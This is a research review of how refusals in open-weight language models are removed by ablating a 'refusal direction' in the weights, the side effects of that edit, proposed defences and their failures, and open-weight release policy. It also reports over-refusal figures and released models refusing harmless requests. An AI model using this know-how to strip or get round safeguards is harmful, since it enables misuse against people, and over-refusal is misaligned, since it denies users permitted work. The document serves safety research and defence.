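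Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to subjects that models refuse. They also cite an earlier finding that TruthfulQA scores fall when fine-tuning removes refusals. So the edit may have removed some of the caution that the test rewards, rather than knowledge of the facts, though they did not test this explanation.

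The tests left out the chat template, following a public leaderboard's practice, which keeps the scores comparable with published ones. But much of the computation that determines whether a model refuses happens at the template's tokens, so the tests could have missed a side effect that occurs only in conversations.

Young's 2025 study found larger and less even losses in mathematics. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it compared the original with three versions edited in different ways. The GSM8K scores, in per cent, were:

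| Model | Original | Lowest edited score | Highest edited score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 |

The changes ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so seven of the nine changes, including the gain, could be noise. The loss of 18.81 points is too large to be noise, and DeepSeek's loss of 4.47 points also exceeds the margin. On MMLU and a test of common sense, no version lost more than 1.6 points.

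Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share parts of the network. Mathematics may also be more fragile, because an error in one step carries into the rest of the solution. The other two edited versions of Yi kept their mathematical ability, so the loss depended on the editing method as well as the model. But the study reports refusal rates for only one of the three methods. The versions that kept their mathematical ability may have done so because they also kept more of their refusals.

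First-token divergence was a poor guide to how much these models lost in mathematics. Of the three versions with reported divergences, DeepSeek had the lowest, 0.043, but lost 4.5 points. Mistral had the highest, 0.317, and lost only 0.2 points. Yi had a divergence of 0.248 and lost 18.8 points.

### Compliance without competence

Standard tests measure ability on harmless tasks, so they do not show whether an edited model can carry out the requests it used to refuse. *Willing but Unable* (2026) examined this by asking programming models of three sizes to introduce security flaws into code. After the edit, refusals were at or near zero for all three sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded in 25% and 48% of cases on two test sets, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models succeeded in 88% to 97%.

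The 3-billion-parameter model had refused at most 7% of the requests before the edit, and the edit did not detectably change its success rate. It often seemed to understand the instruction but could not make the change. But the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on one set of requests rose from 21.7% to 90.0%. Refusals had kept the larger models from using skills they already had, whereas the small model lacked the skills, and removing refusals does not add them.

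Young's 2026 paper cites a similar gap in *Ablating Safety* (2026), where removing a single direction raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50 but raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47. The task score was the share of required concepts that appeared in the answer. A reply to an out-of-scope request counted as unsafe compliance if it contained procedural language and was not a refusal, whether or not the procedure would work, so the compliance figure measures willingness more than ability.

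Researchers can check competence more safely with harmless questions that have known answers. Young cites a study of models trained to refuse harmless topics, in which bypassing the refusals lowered accuracy by up to 92%. That is the largest drop across bypass methods in general, not an estimate for weight edits, but it shows that a model can stop refusing and still answer much worse than it otherwise would.

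### Decisions on a task without refusals

If a model refuses part of a test, it is hard to separate a side effect from the removal of refusals. Fafuła avoided this with a task that the models never refused. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the coming week. It read reports from four analysts and the transcript of a debate, then gave its prediction, its reasons, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a sentence admitting a weakness in its decision.

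The study tested the original and edited versions of two mixture-of-experts models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B. Each version made five predictions per week for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, which is 5,400 predictions per version and 21,600 in total. Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between versions should reflect a change in inclination rather than skill. No version predicted prices better than the others.

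| Change after the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the admission | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of the admission | −0.95 | −2.17 |

The 95% confidence interval for the increase in optimism was 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Fafuła calculated these intervals by resampling whole weeks, because predictions made in the same week depend on the same market news.

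The design rules out several explanations for the increase:

- The edit can't have released opinions that refusals were holding back, because the original models refused none of their 10,800 decisions.
- A rising market can't explain the difference, because both versions of a model read identical material. In weeks when the market fell, the edited versions were still more optimistic, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.
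- A general failure to follow instructions is unlikely. Every reply had the required format, and the edited Qwen did as well as the original on each check of its answers.
- Differences in how the models ran are unlikely too. Fafuła found that the edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions, discarded all its results, and ran it again with the correct template.

Fafuła also rejects the idea that edited models just speak more freely, because that should raise confidence in both families, and confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. This argument is weaker than the others. Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. He chose that cut-off after seeing the data. Confidence clearly changed differently in the two models, but it is less certain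 that the edit had opposite effects large enough to matter in practice.

The models' stated confidence also did not match how consistently they answered. When asked the same question again, every version changed its prediction only 5% to 9% of the time, including the edited Gemma, whose stated confidence was lower.

Fafuła registered three predictions in advance, and only the one about optimism held up. The second concerned confidence of 0.45 or less, which almost never occurred in any version. The third concerned expressions of doubt, but he finalized its word list only after the run, so he treats the drop in uncertainty words as exploratory.

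The study cannot show that removing the refusal direction in particular caused the optimism. A single third party made both edited models by a method that is not fully public, and the study had no comparison model with a random direction removed. It also tested only one role, in Polish. Fafuła notes that the models may have become more positive in general, rather than more optimistic about share prices.

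### Bias that remains after the edit

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports a possibly related change in how models respond to statements about Taiwan. It compared the original and edited versions of NVIDIA's Bolt and a Qwen model. The edit left Bolt's overall position nearly unchanged but made it answer "yes" more often to statements on both sides, including that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. A general shift towards positive answers could explain both this and Fafuła's result, although predicting that a price will rise differs from agreeing with a statement.

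The study's main finding is that the choice of Chinese script changed the models' answers about Taiwan far more than the edit did. Mainland China writes in Simplified characters, while Taiwan uses Traditional ones. The script made no such difference for statements about other countries. In Qwen, the edit removed refusals and some of the stock PRC messaging and moved the answers towards Taiwan's position, but the edited model still affirmed the PRC's position in every script.

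The difference between scripts probably comes from the models' training text. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan written in Simplified characters used terms that reflect the PRC's view several times as often as those written in Traditional characters. A model can learn this association without being trained to refuse, so an edit that targets refusals would not necessarily remove it. The study covers only two models, edited by different methods, so the contrast between Bolt and Qwen may come from the methods.

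### How selective the edit is

The edit usually has little effect on scores on standard ability tests. Across the 42 edited models in Young's 2026 study, the average score on the five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. The larger losses in Gemma 4 and Yi show that the effect depends on the model and on how the edit is made, so a good result for one edited model does not reliably predict the result for another.

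The edit reduces refusals in general, not only refusals of harmful prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts fell significantly in 41 of Young's 42 models, and in the remaining one the edit had also failed to reduce refusals of harmful prompts. Many users would welcome fewer refusals of harmless prompts, and we would expect this effect if the two kinds of refusal share part of a direction.

Changes in judgement on unrelated tasks are the strongest evidence against calling the edit surgical, and the least explained. They may occur because ablation shifts the model's activations on harmless prompts, which the affine edit of Marshall and colleagues avoids on average. If Fafuła's models became more optimistic under ordinary ablation but not under the affine edit, that shift would be the likely cause. If removing a random direction raised optimism as much as removing the refusal direction, the effect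 would not be specific to refusal.

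## Whether a model can be made to keep its refusals

The weight edit works only if a model's refusals depend on a direction that carries most of the refusal signal, someone can estimate that direction from two sets of prompts, and the model is still useful without it. Each defence below tries to make one of these conditions false. Researchers have tested the defences mainly on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

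### Training the model to refuse without the direction

A model that practises refusing while the direction is missing should learn to refuse by other means. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, fine-tuned three chat models in this way. With probability $q$, they removed the refusal direction from the activations while the model processed a harmful request $x$, but still trained it to give the refusal $y$:

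$$\mathcal{L} = -\,q\,\log p_\theta\big(y \mid x,\ \text{direction removed}\big) \;-\; (1-q)\,\log p_\theta\big(y \mid x\big).$$

They also trained on harmless requests with helpful answers, leaving those activations alone.

If the refusal direction $\hat r$ is ablated during training, training has to strengthen refusals through other directions. Ablation replaces an activation $x$ with $Px$, where $P = I - \hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}$. If the loss has gradient $g$ with respect to $Px$, its gradient with respect to $x$ is $Pg$. Since $\hat r^{\mathsf T}Pg = 0$, increasing the component along $\hat r$ at that point does not lower the loss.

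Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removed the direction at random layers and token positions, including positions within the reply. They also trained the models to return to a refusal after the first words of a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful reply when the researchers ablated its refusal direction:

| Study and model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the direction removed |
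|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| Xie and colleagues, Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Ordinary refusal training helped much less in every model, so extra training on refusals does not explain the results. The two studies' rates are not comparable, as the first column shows for Llama 3 8B, because the studies used different prompts and judges. Yu and colleagues also set the component to its average on harmless prompts instead of zero.

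The trained models still depended partly on the direction. In Yu and colleagues' test, ablating it raised the rate of harmful replies from 7.6% to 10.4% in the trained Llama 3, but from 5.8% to 21.1% in Mistral and from 5.2% to 18.8% in Gemma. Under ablation, the trained Llama 3 often began its reply in the same friendly tone as the original model, but then refused.

When Xie and colleagues removed the original Llama 2's refusal direction from the trained model, it gave no harmful replies, but when they removed a new direction computed from the trained model, 36.9% of its replies were harmful. Training had made the old direction unimportant, but refusals still depended partly on a new one that the same averaging method could find. Young cites a related finding by Lan and colleagues that adversarial training of one 7-billion-parameter model moved its representation of refusal to an earlier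 layer without spreading it over more dimensions.

This did not happen in Llama 3. Xie and colleagues removed directions found by three other methods, two of them based on the refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues, and the model gave harmful replies at most 1.3% of the time. We don't know why the two Llama models differ.

Refusal may move during training, which is a reason to keep recomputing the direction, as Yu and colleagues did. Xie and colleagues also tried this, but ablation still produced harmful replies 75.8% of the time. They say the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed the removal and addition tests, so they computed one direction in advance and kept it. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell which choice is better in general.

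How often the direction is removed during training also matters. Xie and colleagues made one random draw for the layer and one for the token, each with probability $p$, and removed the direction only if both succeeded, so the overall probability of removal was $p^2$. Raising $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5 (and so $p^2$ from 0.09 to 0.25) lowered harmful replies under ablation from 73.5% to 3.3% in Llama 3. (The main results give 0.2% for the same setting, so repeated measurements seem to differ by a few points.) When the direction is rarely removed, the model apparently learns little about refusing without it.

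Over-refusal also rose with more removal, from 20.0% with none to 28.5% at $p = 0.5$ and 49.5% when the direction was always removed. Xie and colleagues say that their method does not significantly increase over-refusal, but their comparison leaves out the original models. Yu and colleagues included the original models, and the share of harmless but risky-sounding prompts that Llama 3 answered barely changed, from 97.2% to 97.6%.

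### Spreading the signal

Standard refusals are short and alike, which may be why one direction can carry them. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, therefore trained models to give longer ones. An extended refusal begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, and then explains why the request is wrong. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 such refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers, computed a new refusal direction from each, and edited the weights:

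| Model | Refusals, before and after the edit | Coherent replies after the edit | MMLU, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% | 47.5 → 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, extended refusals | 100.0% → 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, original | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% | 65.6 → 64.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, extended refusals | 100.0% → 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
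| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% | 60.9 → 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 100.0% → 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

Refusals fell by 3 to 9 points in the trained models and by 78 to 80 points in the originals. The researchers picked whichever direction lowered refusals most while keeping at least 70% of replies coherent, so a poor choice of direction is unlikely to explain the difference.

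They conclude that extended refusals spread the signal over many directions and tie it to the model's other abilities. The loss of about 5 points on MMLU in two of the models supports this, because it shows that removing the direction now damages other abilities. But Qwen 2.5 3B kept nearly all its refusals while losing only half a point, so the defence can work without that damage. Alternatively, the choice to refuse may now happen later, after the overview, so that a direction computed from the prompt misses much of it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

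The refusal rates may also include replies that were not refusals. The judge sorted replies only into safe and unsafe, so a harmless overview or some incoherent text could count as a refusal. The study also has no comparison model trained on short refusals to the same requests. Xie and colleagues' results for ordinary refusal training suggest that such a model would have lost most of its refusals.

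Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a mathematical reason why uniform refusals might concentrate the signal. Suppose $u_w$ is the unembedding vector for word $w$, $p_w$ is the probability the model gives that word, and the training example starts with word $r$. The gradient of the loss on this first word, with respect to the final activation $h$, is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = \sum_w p_w u_w - u_r.$$

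Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards $u_r$. The examples all push towards the same vector if every refusal starts with "I", but in different directions if refusals start in many ways.

Labunets measures concentration by the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest one:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

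Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of $11/9 \approx 1.2$, which is close to one direction. For a table that records only the first word of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I" and 16 if they are split equally among 16 first words. The activations may not match this exactly, because the gradient also depends on the model's predictions and passes through the earlier layers.

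To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different opening words in the refusals from 1 to 16. He compared the versions at the first point where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Versions with more varied openings had a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers, and ablating a single direction reduced their refusals less.

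This evidence comes from one small model and harmless questions. Labunets did not test removing several directions, which might still disable refusals if the signal has spread from one direction to a few. He calls varied refusals alone "unlikely a complete defense". Varied openings also seem to matter less if a model writes out its reasoning or a topic overview before it refuses, since the first word then has little to do with the decision.

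### Hiding the direction

Another group of defences leaves refusal as it is and interferes with the estimate. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, changes the weights so that the model writes its refusal signal along a random vector, called an alias. For a single direction $\hat r$ and alias $a$, the new output projection is

$$W' = W + (a - \hat r)\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}W = \big(W - \hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}W\big) + a\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}W.$$

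The part in brackets is weight orthogonalisation, the edit that the defence is meant to stop. The last term writes the removed signal back along $a$. In the earlier toy example, the matrix gave the output $(3, 2, 1)$, with a component of 3.4 along $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. If the alias $a$ is $(0, 0, 0.1)$, the new output is $(0.96, -0.72, 1.34)$. The signal is still there, but it now makes up only 0.34 of the third number and could easily be lost among other differences between prompts.

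Later blocks would not process the alias correctly, so Truong also adjusts the matrices that read the residual stream. This makes their outputs on the changed stream match their original outputs as closely as a low-rank change allows. The model does not need retraining.

Truong reports a refusal score, which is not a percentage and can be negative, before and after the edit. In Gemma 2 9B, the edit lowered the score from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. The 14.7-point difference between the scores after the edit is large, but Truong notes that the edit still partly succeeded against the defence. The defence also lowered Gemma's score on the GSM8K mathematics test from 56.2% to 33.6%.

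In Llama 3 8B, the defence did little harm, but the score after the edit was only 2.2 points higher with it (7.8) than without it (5.7). If the score is the log-odds of a refusal, as in Arditi and colleagues' measure, the undefended model was still almost certain to begin with a refusal after the edit, so the edit was too weak in this model to test the defence.

In *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, a conference abstract of the same work, Truong calls the improvement in Gemma the largest among the defences tested. The full results contradict this, because a rival method scored 0.9 after the edit, compared with −1.3 for aliases, although it lowered the GSM8K score even further, to 16.8%.

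*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) hides the refusal direction by building stronger decoy signals into the weights. These signals differ between harmful and harmless prompts but lie at right angles to the refusal direction. In the toy case, the true difference in means is $(3, 4, 0)$. A decoy that adds 20 to the third coordinate for harmful prompts changes the estimate to $(3, 4, 20)$, whose cosine with $\hat r$ is 0.24. If a matrix writes only along $\hat r$, removing the estimated direction takes away about 6% of what it writes there ($0.24^2$).

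One decoy may not be enough if an edit removes several directions, because the refusal direction could be among them. More decoys help, but the paper describes a trade-off between how strong they are and how many directions they cover. According to Young, decoys lowered the success rate of one weight edit on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%.

Both defences have to be in place before the developer publishes the model. Truong points out that aliases are useless if anyone can still download the unprotected weights. The same must also be true of every other defence in this section.

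### Starting in pretraining

Post-training adds refusals to a model that can already write harmful answers, which may explain why removing them leaves a capable model that complies with harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) tries to avoid this by changing the pretraining data. Its full recipe rewrites harmful passages as educational or cautionary ones, tags harmful content, and adds conversations with refusals.

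*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compares versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with different parts of this recipe. According to Young, the version trained with the full recipe best resisted the removal of its refusal direction.

Leaving harmful text out of the training data does not seem to help. *Safety Pretraining* measured how often attacks succeeded after further training on harmless mathematics problems. Filtering the data down to safe text raised the success rate, while the full recipe gave the lowest rate, 20.0%. A plausible reason is that a model has to encounter dangerous subjects to learn to respond to them cautiously. These results concern ordinary fine-tuning, not the weight edit, and a model this small may have had little harmful ability to begin with.

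### Defences against other kinds of modification

All these defences guard against the removal of a direction, but someone with the weights can change the model in other ways. Fine-tuning, for example, does not require estimating a refusal direction, and Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their study.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes to guide safety training. In the models whose probes kept updating during training, a fresh removal of the refusal direction changed the average harmfulness score on 40 prompts by only −0.03 to +0.07. However, supervised fine-tuning of the same models undid the safety gained from this training.

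Defences against fine-tuning do not reliably stop other methods either. Young cites a study of Llama 3.1 8B in which the best of many attempted weight edits succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against models with such defences, compared with 99% without them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) also found that these defences often failed against simple, well-known methods that earlier evaluations had left out.

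A claim that a safeguard lasts is therefore only as strong as the tests behind it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes its method as the first to be robust under the rigorous evaluation it reports, but the method may not be robust under a different one. Young cites Qi and colleagues, who found that small changes to how an attack is set up can reverse the conclusion about whether a safeguard lasts.

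Tests of defences against direction removal have the same weakness. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes making the refusal direction inseparable, lists the attacks used to evaluate earlier defences, which each paper's researchers chose themselves. Truong selected the defence's settings partly by how well refusals survived an attack, then tested it only against weight orthogonalisation.

### Whether newer models resist better

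Developers have changed how they train models since 2024, so newer models might keep more of their refusals even without a special defence. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family:

| Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 3.8 27B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
| OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
| Mistral Small 2409 | Mistral Small 3.2 |
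| Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3.5 4B |

He edited all of them using the same prompts, the same nominal amount of searching for a good edit, and the same limit on how far the edited model could depart from the original. An automatic judge then counted refusals of 972 harmful prompts that were not used to choose the edits. After edits that remove directions, the newer release refused anywhere from 1 point less to 37 points more than the older one. With a method that adjusts the weights without first estimating a direction, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more.

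These ranges look like good evidence that some newer models resist better, and 972 prompts are enough to measure the refusal rate of one edited model to within about 3 points. But the search for an edit involves chance, and a second search on the same model can end with a noticeably different edit. If we take the 9 points by which Young's repeated runs typically varied as the standard deviation of a single run, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of

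$$\sqrt{9^2 + 9^2} \approx 12.7 \text{ points},$$

and a 95% interval of about ±25 points. More prompts would not narrow this, because they would only measure the same two edited models more precisely.

Young combined the results of several direction-based edits in each pair, which averages out some of the chance variation. He then calculated the intervals twice, assuming first that run-to-run variation is the same for every model and then that it grows with the refusal rate. Only the increase from OLMo 2 to Olmo 3.1 had an interval that excluded zero both times. Even this result relies on variation estimated from a few repeated runs on other models.

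The increase in Olmo also has no established cause. The leak through output normalisation could explain only about 4 points of it, because accounting for the leak lowered refusals by about 4 points more in Olmo 3.1 than in OLMo 2. Changes in safety training might explain more, but Young did not measure how either model represents refusal.

Whether the newer Gemma release kept more refusals than its predecessor depended on the prompts. It kept more overall, but only because of a set of requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, it kept fewer.

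Young's results do not support a general trend towards greater resistance, but a modest trend could easily go undetected in five pairs with this much noise. His estimate of how much of the variation between pairs reflects real differences ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the assumptions. He also cites a comparison of 24 open models in which a model's safety training and architecture predicted its susceptibility better than its size did.

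### What a robustness test should report

The disagreements above suggest what a developer or auditor would need to report before claiming that a model keeps its refusals:

- **Results for a direction computed from the defended model.** Testing only with the original model's direction would have made Llama 2 look fully protected in Xie and colleagues' study, when the true rate of harmful replies was 36.9%.
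- **Several kinds of modification.** These should include removing more than one direction, weight changes that do not rely on an estimated direction, and fine-tuning on both harmful and harmless data. The report should say which of them the developers used while designing the defence.
- **The effort spent on each attack.** Young's refusal rates describe what remained after a fixed amount of searching and under a fixed limit on side effects. Someone willing to search longer or accept more damage might remove more.
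- **Repeated runs.** With a standard deviation of 9 points, an interval of ±10 points for the difference between two models takes about seven runs on each.
- **Refusal rates before the modification.** A newer model may refuse more afterwards only because it refused more to begin with.
- **Separate results for each source of prompts**, with the judge checked against human labels on modified models.
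- **The cost of the defence**, including over-refusal and ability compared with the original model, and whether the replies obtained after a modification are actually competent.

Comparing the defence with ordinary refusal training on the same data would also show whether the defence itself helped the model keep its refusals. Yu et al. and Xie et al. made this comparison, but Abu Shairah et al. did not.

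*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously test how their models behave after someone removes the safeguards.

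## What removable refusals mean for open-weight release

No defence tested so far reliably preserves a model's refusals against every kind of modification. This matters most when a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a very capable model. The argument against relying on refusals is as follows:

1. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it privately.
2. Removing its refusals costs little and leaves most of its abilities intact.
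3. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them or undo other people's changes.
4. Some open-weight models could help to cause serious harm if they complied with every request.
5. Refusal training alone therefore can't prevent serious misuse of those models.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrow. Refusals may still stop people who use a model as released. The argument doesn't show that developers should keep weights private, because that also depends on the benefits of publishing them.

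### Who can get and run an edited model

Not everyone who can download an open-weight model has the hardware to run it. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 16 bits each, the parameters alone need 640 gigabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that running an edited version at a workable level would take enormous computing power. The models that people can edit and run on a laptop are much smaller and less capable.

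Hosted access lets people use an edited model without having the hardware to run it or knowing how to edit one. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) describes a Californian start-up that launched an edited version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, which customers can use through a web browser. Wright (2026), also in Gizmodo, reports that the company launched a cheaper model in October.

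Edited models are also easy to find. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, the hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures count uploads, which can include several versions of one model, so they don't measure how many people use the models. Nobody has good figures on use because the models run on private computers, where their developers can't monitor them.

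### What it costs to remove refusals

Arditi and colleagues estimated that their method could remove refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of compute. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a much larger recent model, for Anthropic. They spent about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400, on editing it, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. The edit reduced refusal rates on three sets of harmful prompts to about 3%, 2% and 12%. The edited model did as well as the original on a science test and scored only a few per cent lower on some of the cyber tests.

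A criminal group or a company could easily afford even $4,400, and only one person has to pay it, because everyone else can copy the result. But removing refusals worked less well on some of the models Young edited. Olmo 3.1, for example, kept many of its refusals, and Gemma 4 lost some of its other abilities.

Some open-weight models can often be made to assist with harmful tasks without editing their weights. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, two simple techniques that left the weights unchanged got GLM-5.3 to take part in harmful tasks 64% and 92% of the time. The edited model took part 100% of the time, although the conditions differed. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

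Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is a reason to look for independent evidence. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2 and found it potentially more robust against hostile prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that users who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, no matter how robust they are.

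### Why the developer cannot undo the edit

A company that keeps its weights private can monitor use, ban users, fix weak safeguards and withdraw a model. The UK's AI Security Institute argues in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing the weights gives up these options permanently. People can copy and redistribute the model, and a hosting site can delete only its own copy.

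AISI notes that open weights also benefit users, who can adapt a model to their own tasks, run it without sending data to anyone, and rely on it because its provider can't change or withdraw it. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including most experiments on refusal directions.

### How capability changes the risk

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that their method did "not substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing weights. Fine-tuning could already remove refusals, and their method only made removing them slightly easier. They thought the risk from then-current models might be relatively low, but warned that it could become significant as models improved.

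Their argument concerns the risk the edit adds, which depends on how many more people can remove refusals and how much harm each could do with the resulting model. Both have probably increased. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to take a senior data scientist, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. More capable models could also let each of these people do more harm. But greater capability also makes fine-tuned models more dangerous, so it is a reason to worry about removable refusals in general, not only about this edit.

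The evidence on capability is clearest for hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another leading open-weight model performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For models from most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from these results whether open-weight models would match the large improvement Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought in April 2026.

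GLM-5.3 soon came close to Mythos Preview on two tests. It produced complete exploits for known vulnerabilities in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference well within sampling error. In a harder test, it took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, compared with 6 for Mythos Preview. Real targets may be harder to attack, since some tests, such as AISI's simulated networks, have no active defenders. Hacking results are also weak evidence about other dangers, such as biological weapons.

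Reports of misuse remain anecdotal. WXXI News mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack, and a cybercrime forum where one user recommended a tool for removing refusals to another who wanted to make scam calls. These cases show that people with harmful aims are interested in such models, but not how much the models helped them, and a model that complies may still do the task badly.

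Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, worries more about models encouraging violence than about the information they provide. He told NPR that some edited models respond to violent plans with cheerful approval, which could push an isolated person further. A model would not need to be very capable to cause this kind of harm, so the fourth premise may understate the danger of weaker models.

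### The case for models that do not refuse

Security researchers often need a model to do what an attacker would do, for example to find out whether a flaw is exploitable or to test how their systems respond to an attack. A model that refuses such requests is of little use to them. Hunter says that police could use modified models to simulate terrorist attacks. Ordinary users also complain about refusals. Gizmodo reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers said it refused harmless requests about biology and cybersecurity.

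Another objection is that a few companies decide what a model may discuss. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a removal tool, told NPR that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He thinks that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would use them to keep their power.

Critics say the start-up's hosted service can't tell defenders from attackers. SC Media, summarising a TechCrunch article, says the company had not introduced robust identity checks. Wright adds that in TechCrunch's tests, the service agreed to write code for stealing passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. The company says it blocks some content, including text describing child sexual abuse. A hosted service can therefore enforce some rules that people who download the weights can ignore.

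Defenders' needs do not by themselves justify access for everyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Approved defenders get a model that will help them, but the companies decide who qualifies, which is what Weidmann objects to. Security firms also disagree about how useful edited models are. According to SC Media, some value them for simulating attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

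### Safeguards that do not depend on refusal

Removing a model's refusals will not enable it to do something dangerous that it never learned how to do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models knew much less about the filtered subjects, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted learning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

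In *Safety Pretraining*, filtering the data down to safe text made later attacks more successful. This need not contradict the result from O'Brien and colleagues, because they measured what their models knew, while *Safety Pretraining* measured whether a model gave harmful replies. A filtered model might comply more readily with harmful requests but know less that would help an attacker.

Filtering has two main limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Developers also can't remove every dangerous ability without losing useful ones. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point points out that a model trained to reason like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives. Similarly, finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

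Developers need to know what a model can do before they release it, and refusals can hide this. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often. If this happened with an open-weight model, developers would learn almost nothing from the result about what an edited copy could do. Testing a version with its refusals removed would give a better estimate, although a low score might only mean that the edit had damaged the model. Comparing several modified versions would help rule this out.

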